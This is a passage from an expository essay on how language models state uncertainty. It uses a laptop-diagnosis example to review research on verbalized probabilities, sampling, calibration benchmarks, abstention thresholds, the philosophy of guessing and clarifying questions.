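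In Jhang's own experiment, models gave several estimates of one probability instead of several answers. Each model read a short description of a scene and stated how likely a claim about it was, either as one figure or as five possible figures with weights, which Jhang averaged. For the battery, the model might give 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 60% and put most weight on the middle three. Jhang tested 15 setups, including versions of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all of them, asking for five figures reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale, by 7 to 39 percentage points. The claims had no known true probabilities, so the less extreme figures may not have been more accurate. In most setups, the averaged figure also moved less than the single figure when the model received new evidence.

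#### Verbalized Sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that looks almost the same as a top-K prompt but has a different aim. Its standard prompt asks for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numeric probability. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below 10%, which could bring up rarer causes of a laptop shutting down.

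Zhang and colleagues explain the method by comparing typical replies to three kinds of prompt. A request for one joke about coffee produces the most typical joke. A request for five jokes produces a list in which all of them count equally. When the prompt also asks for probabilities, the typical reply is itself a distribution, which can resemble the one the model learned before post-training. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged the stated probabilities over ten trials. The averages closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text.

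California's probability reflects how often people write about it, and California is no more correct an answer than Vermont. Similarly, if the same prompt gives the battery 50%, this may only mean that half of what people write about laptops shutting down mentions batteries. Owners might discuss batteries more often than power circuits because they can replace a battery themselves. A prompt for diagnosis should therefore ask for the probability that each cause is the right one, and someone still has to check the figures against actual repairs.

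Verbalized Sampling does find more answers than repeatedly asking for one. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 40 questions that had at least 20 right answers. Verbalized Sampling produced more of those answers than the other prompts they tried, with almost no wrong ones. But asking for probabilities may not be the reason. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. When Llama 8B could give up to 100 answers, the plain request produced 92% of the valid ones, compared with 89% for Verbalized Sampling. For a list of possible faults, the plain request would probably work just as well.

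### Sampling, grouping and counting

The most expensive method ignores what the model states about its confidence and counts what it answers. The software sends the owner's question 20 times, at a temperature of 1, in separate conversations. Suppose the replies are these:

| Meaning | Example wordings | Replies | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn battery | "The battery is worn", "Your old battery is failing" | 7 | 35% | 18–57% |
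| Overheating | "It's overheating", "The laptop gets too hot" | 5 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Faulty memory | "Bad RAM", "A faulty memory module" | 3 | 15% | 5–36% |
| Power circuit | "A fault in the power circuit" | 2 | 10% | 3–30% |
| Something else | A virus, a failing disk, a stuck power button | 3 | 15% | 5–36% |

The software has to group the replies by meaning before it can count them. One common test is two-way entailment, in which two replies belong together if each implies the other. "The battery is worn" and "Your old battery is failing" pass for this purpose. "The battery is worn" and "There is a hardware fault" don't, because a hardware fault need not be a worn battery. A small model trained to recognize entailment can make these comparisons, as can a larger language model, which Xia and colleagues used in their tests.

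The last column of the table shows how uncertain the shares are. If the model gives an answer with probability *p*, the standard error of its share in *n* samples is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For "battery", the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/20), or about 11 percentage points. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of 18% to 57%. These 20 samples therefore can't show whether the model gives "battery" more than half the time.

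Twenty samples can't reliably identify the best guess either. If the model's true rates are 35% for the battery and 25% for overheating, overheating will come out ahead in about 23% of 20-sample runs and tie with the battery in another 10%. Narrowing the battery's interval to about 5 percentage points either side takes about 350 samples. A cause that the model names 5% of the time will also be missing from 36% of 20-sample runs. The 15% for "something else" counts unusual replies, so it doesn't cover causes that the model never names.

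Semantic entropy summarizes the same groups in one number. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) sampled answers, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. For the 20 replies above, counting the three unusual answers separately, the entropy is 1.68. Without the grouping, 20 different wordings would count as 20 different answers and the entropy would be 3.00, making the model seem much less certain than it is. A high semantic entropy is a useful warning, but unlike the counts, it doesn't show that the battery is the leading answer or that overheating is its main rival.

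#### Agreement is not accuracy

Counting how often sampled answers agree measures what the model tends to say. Meyer and colleagues compared each trivia answer with three more samples and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence. Its AUROC was 0.790 for Sonnet and 0.765 for DeepSeek, well below that of stated confidence. All three extra samples repeated two of Sonnet's eight wrong answers and four of DeepSeek's nine. Three samples allow only four possible shares, which partly explains the lower AUROC, but more samples wouldn't have exposed a mistake that the model makes every time.

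Post-training makes this problem worse, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to choose randomly between two options, with a 70% chance of picking the first. It picked the first in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. In OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published every training stage, the mismatch between the requested distribution and the model's choices grew with each stage of post-training.

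GPT-4o could still describe the 70/30 split when asked, although this proves little because the prompt had stated it. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 questions from US opinion surveys. When they had GPT-4o play 100 different respondents and counted the answers, 46% of the probability was on the wrong options, compared with the real survey. When they asked once for the distribution of answers, the figure was 22%, and this took less computation than sampling.

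If post-training has led a model to name the battery in 90% of its replies, drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but leaves the estimate 55 points too high. Asking the model for the distribution might give a better estimate, if the model still has the knowledge that its replies no longer show.

### SelfReflect and the model's own answers

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied whether a model can describe the range of answers it would give. They wanted replies such as "It's most likely the battery, but it could also be overheating" to match the model's own answer distribution. To test this, they developed SelfReflect, a metric that measures how much of the information in a set of sampled answers a summary preserves.

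The metric works by hiding words. The software first draws 50 answers from the model and obtains a summary to test. It then draws another answer, such as "The cause is overheating", and hides one word, in this case "overheating". A second model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary is "It's the battery", the judge will expect "battery". After reading the 50 answers, it will also give substantial probability to "overheating" and "memory". The score is the distance between the two predictions:

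score = average distance between P(word | summary) and P(word | 50 answers)

In both cases the judge also receives the question and the rest of the answer. The average covers every hidden word except very common ones such as "the", in 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions. Lower scores are better. A summary scores badly if it omits overheating, adds an invented cause, or makes faulty memory sound as likely as the battery. To avoid penalizing synonyms, Kirchhof and colleagues spread the judge's predictions over more words before comparing them.

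The metric was tested on summaries of known quality. In 94% of cases, it rated a complete summary better than one that left out some possibilities and details. A language model asked to rate the summaries directly did so in only 48%. The metric also rated "most likely A, but it could be B" better than a bare statement of the most common answer in 95% of cases, but it was less reliable at distinguishing that wording from a plain "A or B" (74%). Its choices agreed with those of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

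#### The results

Kirchhof and colleagues used three sets of factual questions to test 16 ordinary assistant models and four reasoning models. The ordinary models came from the Qwen, Phi, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, and the smallest had 0.5 billion parameters. Each ordinary model answered greedily, summarized all the possible answers on request, and summarized them again after reasoning step by step. In a fourth method, the software drew 10 or 20 answers from the model and gave them back to it to summarize. The scores below, in thousandths, are for four of the models. The reasoning model QwQ already reasons before its summary, so it has no separate step-by-step score.

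| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Step-by-step summary | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 96 | 105 | – | 90 |

Summarizing 20 samples beat the greedy answer for every model except the smallest, which scored the same either way. Asking directly for a summary usually did worse than giving a single answer, and reasoning models were no better at summarizing directly. People who summarized Qwen2.5 72B's samples by hand scored 90 on a smaller set of questions, about the same as the model's 88, so the models could summarize samples well.

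Models have difficulty predicting their own answers. A model that is shown 20 of its replies only has to describe them. Without them, it has to guess which answers it would give, and it may list plausible ones that it wouldn't. Kirchhof and colleagues found that on 46% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's samples contained different answers that its greedy reply left out. On 36%, the samples all agreed but the step-by-step summary offered alternatives. Prompting for alternatives thus replaced many cases of the first error with cases of the second.

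These results may not contradict Jang and colleagues' finding that describing a distribution worked better than sampling, because the two studies used different standards. Jang and colleagues compared the model's output with a distribution outside the model, such as real survey answers, while SelfReflect compares a summary with the model's own sampled answers. If 18 of 20 sampled answers give the battery as the cause, "I'm 90% sure it's the battery" gets an excellent SelfReflect score, even if the true chance is 35%.

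Being faithful to the samples also improved accuracy somewhat. On one set of real search questions, 71.3% of the greedy answers contained the right answer, compared with 72.2% of the summaries on request, 74.1% of the step-by-step summaries and 76.0% of the summaries of samples. A longer reply has more chances to include the right answer, but length can't explain the whole difference, because the step-by-step summaries were the longest. Drawing and summarizing 20 samples took 4.5 seconds on average, about three times as long as producing a greedy answer.

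### How well current models judge weak guesses

Models usually answer most questions in a calibration test correctly, so the tests provide little evidence about guesses that are probably wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models that look up evidence before answering, is typical in this respect. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried in other material. Stated confidence therefore still clusters near 100% in some recent models, as it did in older ones, but not in all of them.

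Very hard questions are a better test, because even the best models get most of them wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results from February 2026 for the expert-level benchmark of that name:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |

Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, calculates this error by squaring the gaps between each model's stated confidence and its accuracy, averaging them, and taking the square root, so large gaps count for more. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about as often as the battery guess would be. A model with that accuracy would get the same error, 46, if it stated 80% confidence in every answer. Some of the error may come from the answer key, since an outside group estimated that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers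 could be wrong, but that could hardly explain errors this large. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better.

The same Claude model did much better on a test that allowed low confidence figures. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option questions. Some had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, and the higher its stated confidence, the more often it was right. Its Brier score was 0.103, practically the same as that of a human volunteer with internet access. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers.

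On the questions with unknowable answers, the better models erred in the other direction. They tended to state 25%, the chance of a blind guess being right, but were right considerably more often. The format probably contributes to this caution, because having four options gives a model an exact probability to state when it doesn't know the answer. The laptop owner's question provides no such figure, so a model that does well with four options may still revert to high probabilities when it has to come up with the options itself.

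Open problems in mathematics show how far the figures can drift. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then stated a probability for each and tried to solve them. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained:

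| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's forecasts gave an average 62% chance of success, but it solved nine of the problems, or 10%. Solving nine open conjectures is impressive, though the forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.351 when stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25. The selection probably made the overconfidence worse, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The experiment contains no forecasts below 50%, so it doesn't show how the model behaves when it rates an answer as unlikely to be right.

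The order of the forecasts was more useful than their size, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, and 7% of the rest. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first. But like the simulation by Xia and colleagues, this result is about ranking different questions, not the possible answers to one question. Finding out whether a model correctly ranks the battery, overheating and faulty memory for one laptop needs a separate test that scores the probability of every listed answer, not only the first.

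### Turning raw figures into a usable distribution

The probabilities a model gives for competing answers often add up to more than 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in a question separately, although only one could be right. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message. Asking for all the candidates in one reply helps, but Jhang notes that even then the total often exceeds 100%.

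Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 100%, but it can leave no room for causes that aren't on the list. Suppose a model diagnosing a fault gives the battery 70%, overheating 50%, faulty memory 30% and the power circuit 20%, for a total of 170%. After rescaling, the battery has 41% and the four causes together have 100%, as if no other cause were possible. If the developer also asks for the probability of "something else" and the model gives it 30%, the total is 200%, and rescaling gives the battery 35% and "something else" 15%. The model's estimate for "something else" can also be wrong. A developer with records of past repairs can check it by counting how often the true cause was missing from the model's list.

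Rewordings cause a different error by splitting one answer's probability, as a finer list of causes does. Suppose a model asked for four causes lists "worn battery" at 20% and "battery no longer holds a charge" at 15%. Overheating then appears to lead at 25%, although the two battery answers total 35%, and the duplicate pushes the power circuit off the list. The software should merge answers with the same meaning before ranking them, then ask for another cause. How much to merge depends on what the owner would do next. The battery answers should be merged because both lead to the same replacement, but merging every cause into "hardware fault" would leave the owner with nothing to act on.

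The last step is to correct the figures using past cases. If answers with a stated confidence of 80% turned out to be right 40% of the time, the software can replace 80% with 40%. This works well as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. Kumaran and colleagues took the questions for their correction and their experiment from the same collection, which is the easiest case. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that even a model with informative self-assessments becomes less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

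GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by different amounts on different tasks. When it looked up evidence to answer questions, the answers it gave with 98% confidence were right about 82% of the time. When the Ultra version forecast its success on open conjectures, it solved 37.5% of the problems it had given itself an 80% to 89% chance of solving, though there were only eight of them. A correction based on the first task would have lowered the second set of forecasts by perhaps 15 points, when they needed to fall by about 45. A developer who has calibrated a model on trivia would therefore need to recalibrate it on a new set of cases with confirmed faults before trusting its 35% estimate that a laptop's battery is at fault.

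## Deciding whether to give the guess, a broader answer or none

An assistant that gives the battery a 35% chance of being the cause can still name it, or it can give a broader answer such as "a power or heat problem", ask the owner a question, look for more evidence, or decline to guess. The right choice depends on how bad a mistake would be, how easily someone could check, and what the owner will do after reading the reply. An owner who is about to order a battery needs a more reliable answer than one who only wants to know where to look first.

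### The threshold rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed scoring models the way some exams score students. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The examiner picks *t*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and states it in the question. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is

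*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds *t* and otherwise respond "I don't know." At *t* = 0, there is no penalty for a mistake and every guess is worth making, as with right-or-wrong rewards. At *t* = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and "It's the battery" scores 0.35 − 0.65, or −0.30 on average. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the same answer averages −5.5.

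A laptop owner's costs determine how likely a diagnosis must be before it is worth acting on. Suppose a new battery costs $80 and is useless if the fault lies elsewhere, while a working laptop is worth $200 to the owner. Buying the battery gains $120 if the guess is right and loses $80 if it is wrong. It pays on average only if the chance that the guess is right is above 80/200, or 40%. At 35%, the owner loses an average of $10. If the battery cost $50, the threshold would be 25%, and a 35% chance would justify buying it.

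Models adjust to a stated threshold, but not enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how each answer would be scored. The models declined more questions as the penalty for mistakes rose. But when the penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. All four improved when they answered each question twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 per question.

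Training can also make a model more responsive to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed. The paper attributes that failure to the training algorithm, which rescaled the points within each group of answers and so mostly erased the effect of the penalty's size. Without this step, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%.

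That is still short of 90%, and the model did much worse where its guesses were weakest. On one set of hard factual questions, it was right only 5% of the time when it had to answer. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 38 points below the stated threshold. A model can't apply the rule well if it overestimates its chance of being right.

### A guess with its probability attached

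The threshold rule compares only a bare answer with no answer, so it has no score for a response like "The battery is the most likely cause, at about 35%." Kalai and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2025 and mentioned hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal doubt. They also noted that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

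A small extension of the rule shows what the probability adds. Multiplying all the points by 1 − *t* changes none of the decisions, but a right answer now earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Suppose many owners ask about their laptops, their thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1, and the assistant doesn't know any of them. These are the average scores:

| Reply | Who acts on it | Average score |
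|---|---|---|
| "It's the battery" | Everyone | −0.15 |
| "I don't know" | Nobody | 0 |
| "The battery, at about 35%" | Owners with a threshold below 35% | 0.06 |

The bare answer averages 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, because the average threshold is 0.5. The answer with a probability averages 0.35²/2, or about 0.061, and does best because owners with little to lose can try the battery while the others hold back. Doubling 0.35²/2 gives 0.1225, which is the chance of being right (0.35) minus the expected Brier score for stating 35% (0.2275). He and colleagues prove an equivalent result for a training method that rewards calibrated confidence. The calculation assumes that owners believe the stated 35%.

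Declining is still better when a guess can't help. For example, an assistant that hasn't computed a hash has no candidate worth naming. Declining is also better when someone would act on the guess without checking it and a mistake would be dangerous. A person loading an elevator needs the weight limit printed inside it, and a guess with a 35% chance of being right is worse than no answer if they trust it.

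### How specific the answer should be

A broader answer is more likely to be right. Worn batteries, overheating and faulty power circuits together account for 70 of the 100 laptops, so "a power or heat problem" is right twice as often as "the battery". Under the threshold rule in its original form, the possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | Chance of being right | *t* = 0.25 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
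|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The battery" | 35% | 0.13 | −0.30 | −1.60 |
| "The battery or overheating" | 60% | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| "A power or heat problem" | 70% | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| "One of the four usual causes" | 85% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| "Something is wrong with it" | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last reply is useless despite its perfect score. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by asking for the most useful response that clears the threshold, but they don't define usefulness.

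The psychologists Yaniv and Foster wrote about this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in 1995. *Guessing as Compression*, which cites them, gives the example of someone who sees a small bird. "A sparrow or an ostrich" is at least as likely to be right as "a sparrow", but nobody would say it.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, turned the trade-off into a formula. Their example is a student named Latif, who has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go. "Not Yale" is odd, although it has a 62% chance of being right. So is "Yale, Stanford or NYU", at 70%, because it leaves out Harvard while including two less likely schools. They propose that people choose the guess with the highest value of

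*P* × *J*^*Q*

Here *P* is the chance that the guess is right, *Q* is the share of possible answers it rules out, and *J*, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about detail. At *J* = 1, detail adds no value, so the safest guess is best. As *J* rises, the best guess about Latif narrows from all four schools to three, then two, and then to "Yale" alone once *J* is above about 10.

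With "something else" as the fifth possible answer, "the battery" rules out four fifths of the answers and "the battery or overheating" three fifths. The battery alone is the better guess only if

0.35 × *J*^0.8 > 0.60 × *J*^0.6

which requires *J* to be above about 15. For values between about 3 and 15, the best guess is "the battery or overheating". The formula leaves out practical stakes, because Dorst and Mandelkern use it to describe what a person's best guess is, and treat what the person should say under threat of a penalty as a separate matter. It therefore can't replace the threshold rule.

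Dorst and Mandelkern's theory also rules out "a power or heat problem" as an answer to "Which part is at fault?", because that answer includes the power circuit (10%) but leaves out faulty memory (15%). "The battery, overheating or memory" covers the same number of causes and is right 75% of the time. But in their theory, the best guess depends on the question. If the owner wants to know what kind of problem it is, "power or heat" is a complete answer, and the most likely one.

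The owner's next step is a good guide to which question matters. An owner choosing a spare part needs the name of the part, but one deciding between a repair shop and reinstalling the operating system needs to know only that the problem is probably power or heat.

People differ in how much detail they prefer, even when they know the odds. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes an experiment in which people guessed the color of a ball from a box of twelve. When nine of the balls were one color, most people named only that color. When there were four colors, with six, three, two and one balls of each, about half named one color and half named two.

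Extra detail can also make a guess more attractive while making it less likely. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% of people chose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people judged which description was the better guess instead of which was more probable. Similarly, a diagnosis of "one dead cell in the battery" might impress an owner more than "a worn battery", although it is less likely (15% against 35%).

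### Mode, median or mean

For a numerical answer, the best guess in the sense of the most likely value is often the wrong figure to give. Suppose the owner asks what the repair will cost, and the bill depends on the cause:

| Cause | Chance | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Worn battery | 35% | $80 |
| Overheating (new fan) | 25% | $120 |
| Faulty memory | 15% | $140 |
| Something else | 15% | $200 |
| Power circuit | 10% | $300 |

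The mode, or most likely bill, is $80. The median is $120, because adding up the chances from the cheapest repair passes 50% there. The mean is $139, the sum of each bill multiplied by its chance. Each of these figures is the best answer under a different measure of error:

| Figure given | Chance of being exactly right | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, $80 | 35% | $59 | 7,940 |
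| Median, $120 | 25% | $47 | 4,820 |
| Mean, $139 | 0% | $51 | 4,459 |

The mode suits questions where a close answer is no better than any other wrong answer, such as the code for a lock. It is a poor budget for the owner, since the bill is never below $80 and is above it 65% of the time. The median is better if the owner wants an estimate that is as close as possible to the bill on average. The mean suits a repair shop that wants to charge all 100 owners the same price and break even, because 100 × $139 equals the total of their bills. Nobody's bill is $139, so the assistant should call it an average and not the expected bill for this laptop.

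Sometimes an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. If being a dollar short is four times as bad as having a dollar left over, the owner should set aside enough to cover the bill with a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, which is $200 in this example. This has the same form as the threshold rule, where a 4-point penalty for a mistake gives *t* = 0.8.

### Whether a guess below 50% can be asserted

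Dorst and Mandelkern defend both choosing "the battery" as a guess and stating it as a fact. They propose a general rule of conversation, "Say Your Guess", under which a speaker should answer a question with their best guess. Their evidence is that people do this all the time. For example, someone who thinks Yale is Latif's most likely choice, but that he probably won't choose it, can answer "He'll end up at Yale" without seeming to break any rule. By that standard, "It's the battery" would be an acceptable reply at 35% confidence.

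Holguín (2022) takes a more limited position in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*. He argues that it is reasonable to say "I think A will win" about any clear favorite, however low its chance, because to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. In one of his examples, A holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each, so "I think A will win" is reasonable although A will probably lose. But he holds that asserting it outright or relying on it when making a decision takes stronger evidence. On this view, the assistant can say "I think it's the battery", but the owner shouldn't order a battery as if the matter were settled.

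Other philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that people should assert only what they know. One argument for a strict rule like this is that "It's the battery, but I'm not sure it is" sounds contradictory, while "I think it's the battery, but I'm not sure" sounds normal. If a flat statement only reported the speaker's best guess, both sentences should sound fine. Dorst and Mandelkern acknowledge that sentences like the first are the best argument against their view. They are open to a compromise in which casual remarks need only be good guesses and full assertions require certainty.

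The rule that people should assert only what they believe is hard to apply if their beliefs depend on the question. Holguín finds it plausible that thinking is the same as believing. If so, a model can believe that the fault is the battery when asked "What's wrong with it?" and that it isn't when asked "Is it the battery?" *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) treats this clash as a real problem, since it seems that a person's guesses should both follow the probabilities and be consistent with one another. In this weak sense of belief, a flat "It's the battery" might satisfy Anthropic's requirement that Claude assert only what it believes, but it would still break the company's calibration rule. Saying "There's a 35% chance it's the battery, which is more likely than any other cause" avoids the problem because it answers both questions.

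In the examples that favor "Say Your Guess", such as friends discussing where Latif will study or who will win an election, everyone knows that the speaker is guessing about the future. The laptop, by contrast, already has a definite fault, and its owner could easily assume that the assistant has identified it. The theory of guessing therefore gives good reasons to name the battery, but only weak support for naming it without some sign that it is a guess.

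### Which check comes first

The owner doesn't have to act on the guess at once. If checking for heat takes 5 minutes and testing the battery takes 40, the owner should check for heat first, although the battery is the more likely cause. Assume that there is only one fault, that each check is reliable, and that the owner stops on finding the fault. The average time spent on the two checks is then

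battery first: 40 + 0.65 × 5 = 43.25 minutes

heat first: 5 + 0.75 × 40 = 35 minutes

In general, if causes A and B have chances *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ and their checks take *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ minutes, checking A first is faster when

*c*ᴬ + (1 − *p*ᴬ)*c*ᴮ < *c*ᴮ + (1 − *p*ᴮ)*c*ᴬ

This simplifies to *p*ᴬ/*c*ᴬ > *p*ᴮ/*c*ᴮ, so the check with the higher chance of finding the fault per minute should come first. That chance is 5% for the heat check and about 0.9% for the battery test. The heat check would still come first if the chance of overheating were only 5%. With more than two causes, the owner can sort all the checks the same way. If testing the memory takes 10 minutes, its chance is 1.5% per minute, so it also comes before the battery test, although faulty memory is less than half as likely as a faulty battery.

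Each check that finds nothing makes the remaining causes more likely. If the owner rules out overheating, the chance that the battery is at fault rises from 35% to 35/75, or 47%. If the owner also rules out the memory, the chance rises to 35/60, or 58%. The two checks take 15 minutes, and after them the battery guess is probably right.

At 47%, the battery guess is also above the 40% threshold for spending $80 on a new battery, but buying one isn't necessarily the best next step. Testing the old battery first would save the $80 in the 53% of cases where the fault is elsewhere, which is worth about $43 on average. An owner who values the 40 minutes of testing at less than that should run the test. If the test would take two days at a repair shop, buying the battery might make more sense, especially from a seller who accepts returns.

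The owner should check for a dangerous cause first, even if it is rare. A swollen battery can catch fire, so looking for a bulging case comes before anything else. Some advice doesn't depend on the cause. A laptop that shuts down without warning can lose unsaved work, and several of the possible faults can get worse, so the owner should back up their files now. The assistant can say so without hedging, even though its best guess about the cause is only 35% likely to be right. A reply that puts the backup and the five-minute heat check ahead of the diagnosis is useful to nearly every owner, including the 65 in 100 whose batteries are fine.

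### Asking a question first

A question is another kind of check, and often the cheapest. It is worth asking if the possible answers would lead to different advice. Suppose the assistant asks whether the laptop shuts down only when it is unplugged. For illustration, say that 80% of owners with a worn battery would answer yes, compared with 20% of the others. The answer then changes the probabilities as follows:

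| Cause | Before asking | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn battery | 35% | 68% | 12% |
| Overheating | 25% | 12% | 34% |
| Faulty memory | 15% | 7% | 20% |
| Power circuit | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| Something else | 15% | 7% | 20% |

About 41 of the 100 owners would answer yes, and the battery would be at fault for 28 of them. Of the 59 who answer no, 20 have an overheating laptop, and overheating is now the best guess for this group. The assistant's best guess is therefore right for 48 owners instead of 35, and the question takes each owner only a few seconds. Asking what color the laptop is would take just as long and would not change the guess. If the assistant can find the answer itself, for example by reading the laptop's temperature log, it should do that before asking the owner.

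The assistant has even more reason to ask when the owner's description is ambiguous, because one question can settle what they meant by "shuts down", which testing the laptop can't do. If the likely meanings all call for the same first step, though, the assistant can recommend it without asking.

Asking questions first also changes how people treat the answer that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement the person had been told to apply. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, then receive a self-installation plan with delivery in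 two weeks.

People were more satisfied when the assistant asked questions first, and they felt that it understood them better. They also spent less time reading the reply, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and accepted more replies unchanged:

| Replies accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies | 61% | 76% |
| Replies with a mistake | 39% | 52% |

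Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies that followed questions matched people's preferences better, but that doesn't justify accepting a plan that breaks a fixed requirement. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with a mistake in a part of the plan that a question had covered, where they had most reason to feel understood, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people said they trusted the assistant in general, even though those who had answered questions relied on its replies more.

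The study didn't cover diagnoses or replies that stated a probability. Still, a laptop owner who has just answered a sensible question about charging may be more likely to treat "It's the battery" as established. Even if the owner answers yes, the battery is not at fault in about a third of cases, so the assistant should give the updated probability of 68% along with the answer.

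## How people read a single answer

When a reply leaves out the probability, the owner has to judge the answer by its wording. "It's the battery" contains no hedge, such as "probably". In experiments, people rely on such plain answers about as readily as on answers that express certainty. Many also plan their next step as if the best guess were true, even when they know it may not be.

### What a bare answer implies

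In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described how listeners understand more than a speaker literally says. They assume that the speaker has adequate evidence and gives as much information as the conversation needs. Suppose a mechanic tells a car owner "It's the battery" and stops there. The owner can reasonably conclude that the mechanic is fairly sure, because someone who might buy a battery needs to know about any serious doubt, and the mechanic could have expressed it in a word or two.

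A missing hedge is better evidence of a strong answer when the speaker reliably hedges weak answers and rarely hedges strong ones. Suppose half of a mechanic's diagnoses are weak guesses, and she hedges 90% of those but only 10% of the strong ones. Then 90% of her unhedged diagnoses are strong. If half of an assistant's diagnoses are also weak, but it hedges 5% of them regardless of strength, then half of its unhedged diagnoses are weak, and the car's owner can't infer anything from a missing hedge.

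Language models have tended to hedge too rarely for the inference to work. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked the models to express it, answers marked as certain were right 53% of the time and answers marked as doubtful 32%. The wording therefore carried some information, but a reader who saw "I'm confident" would hardly expect the answer to be wrong 47% of the time.

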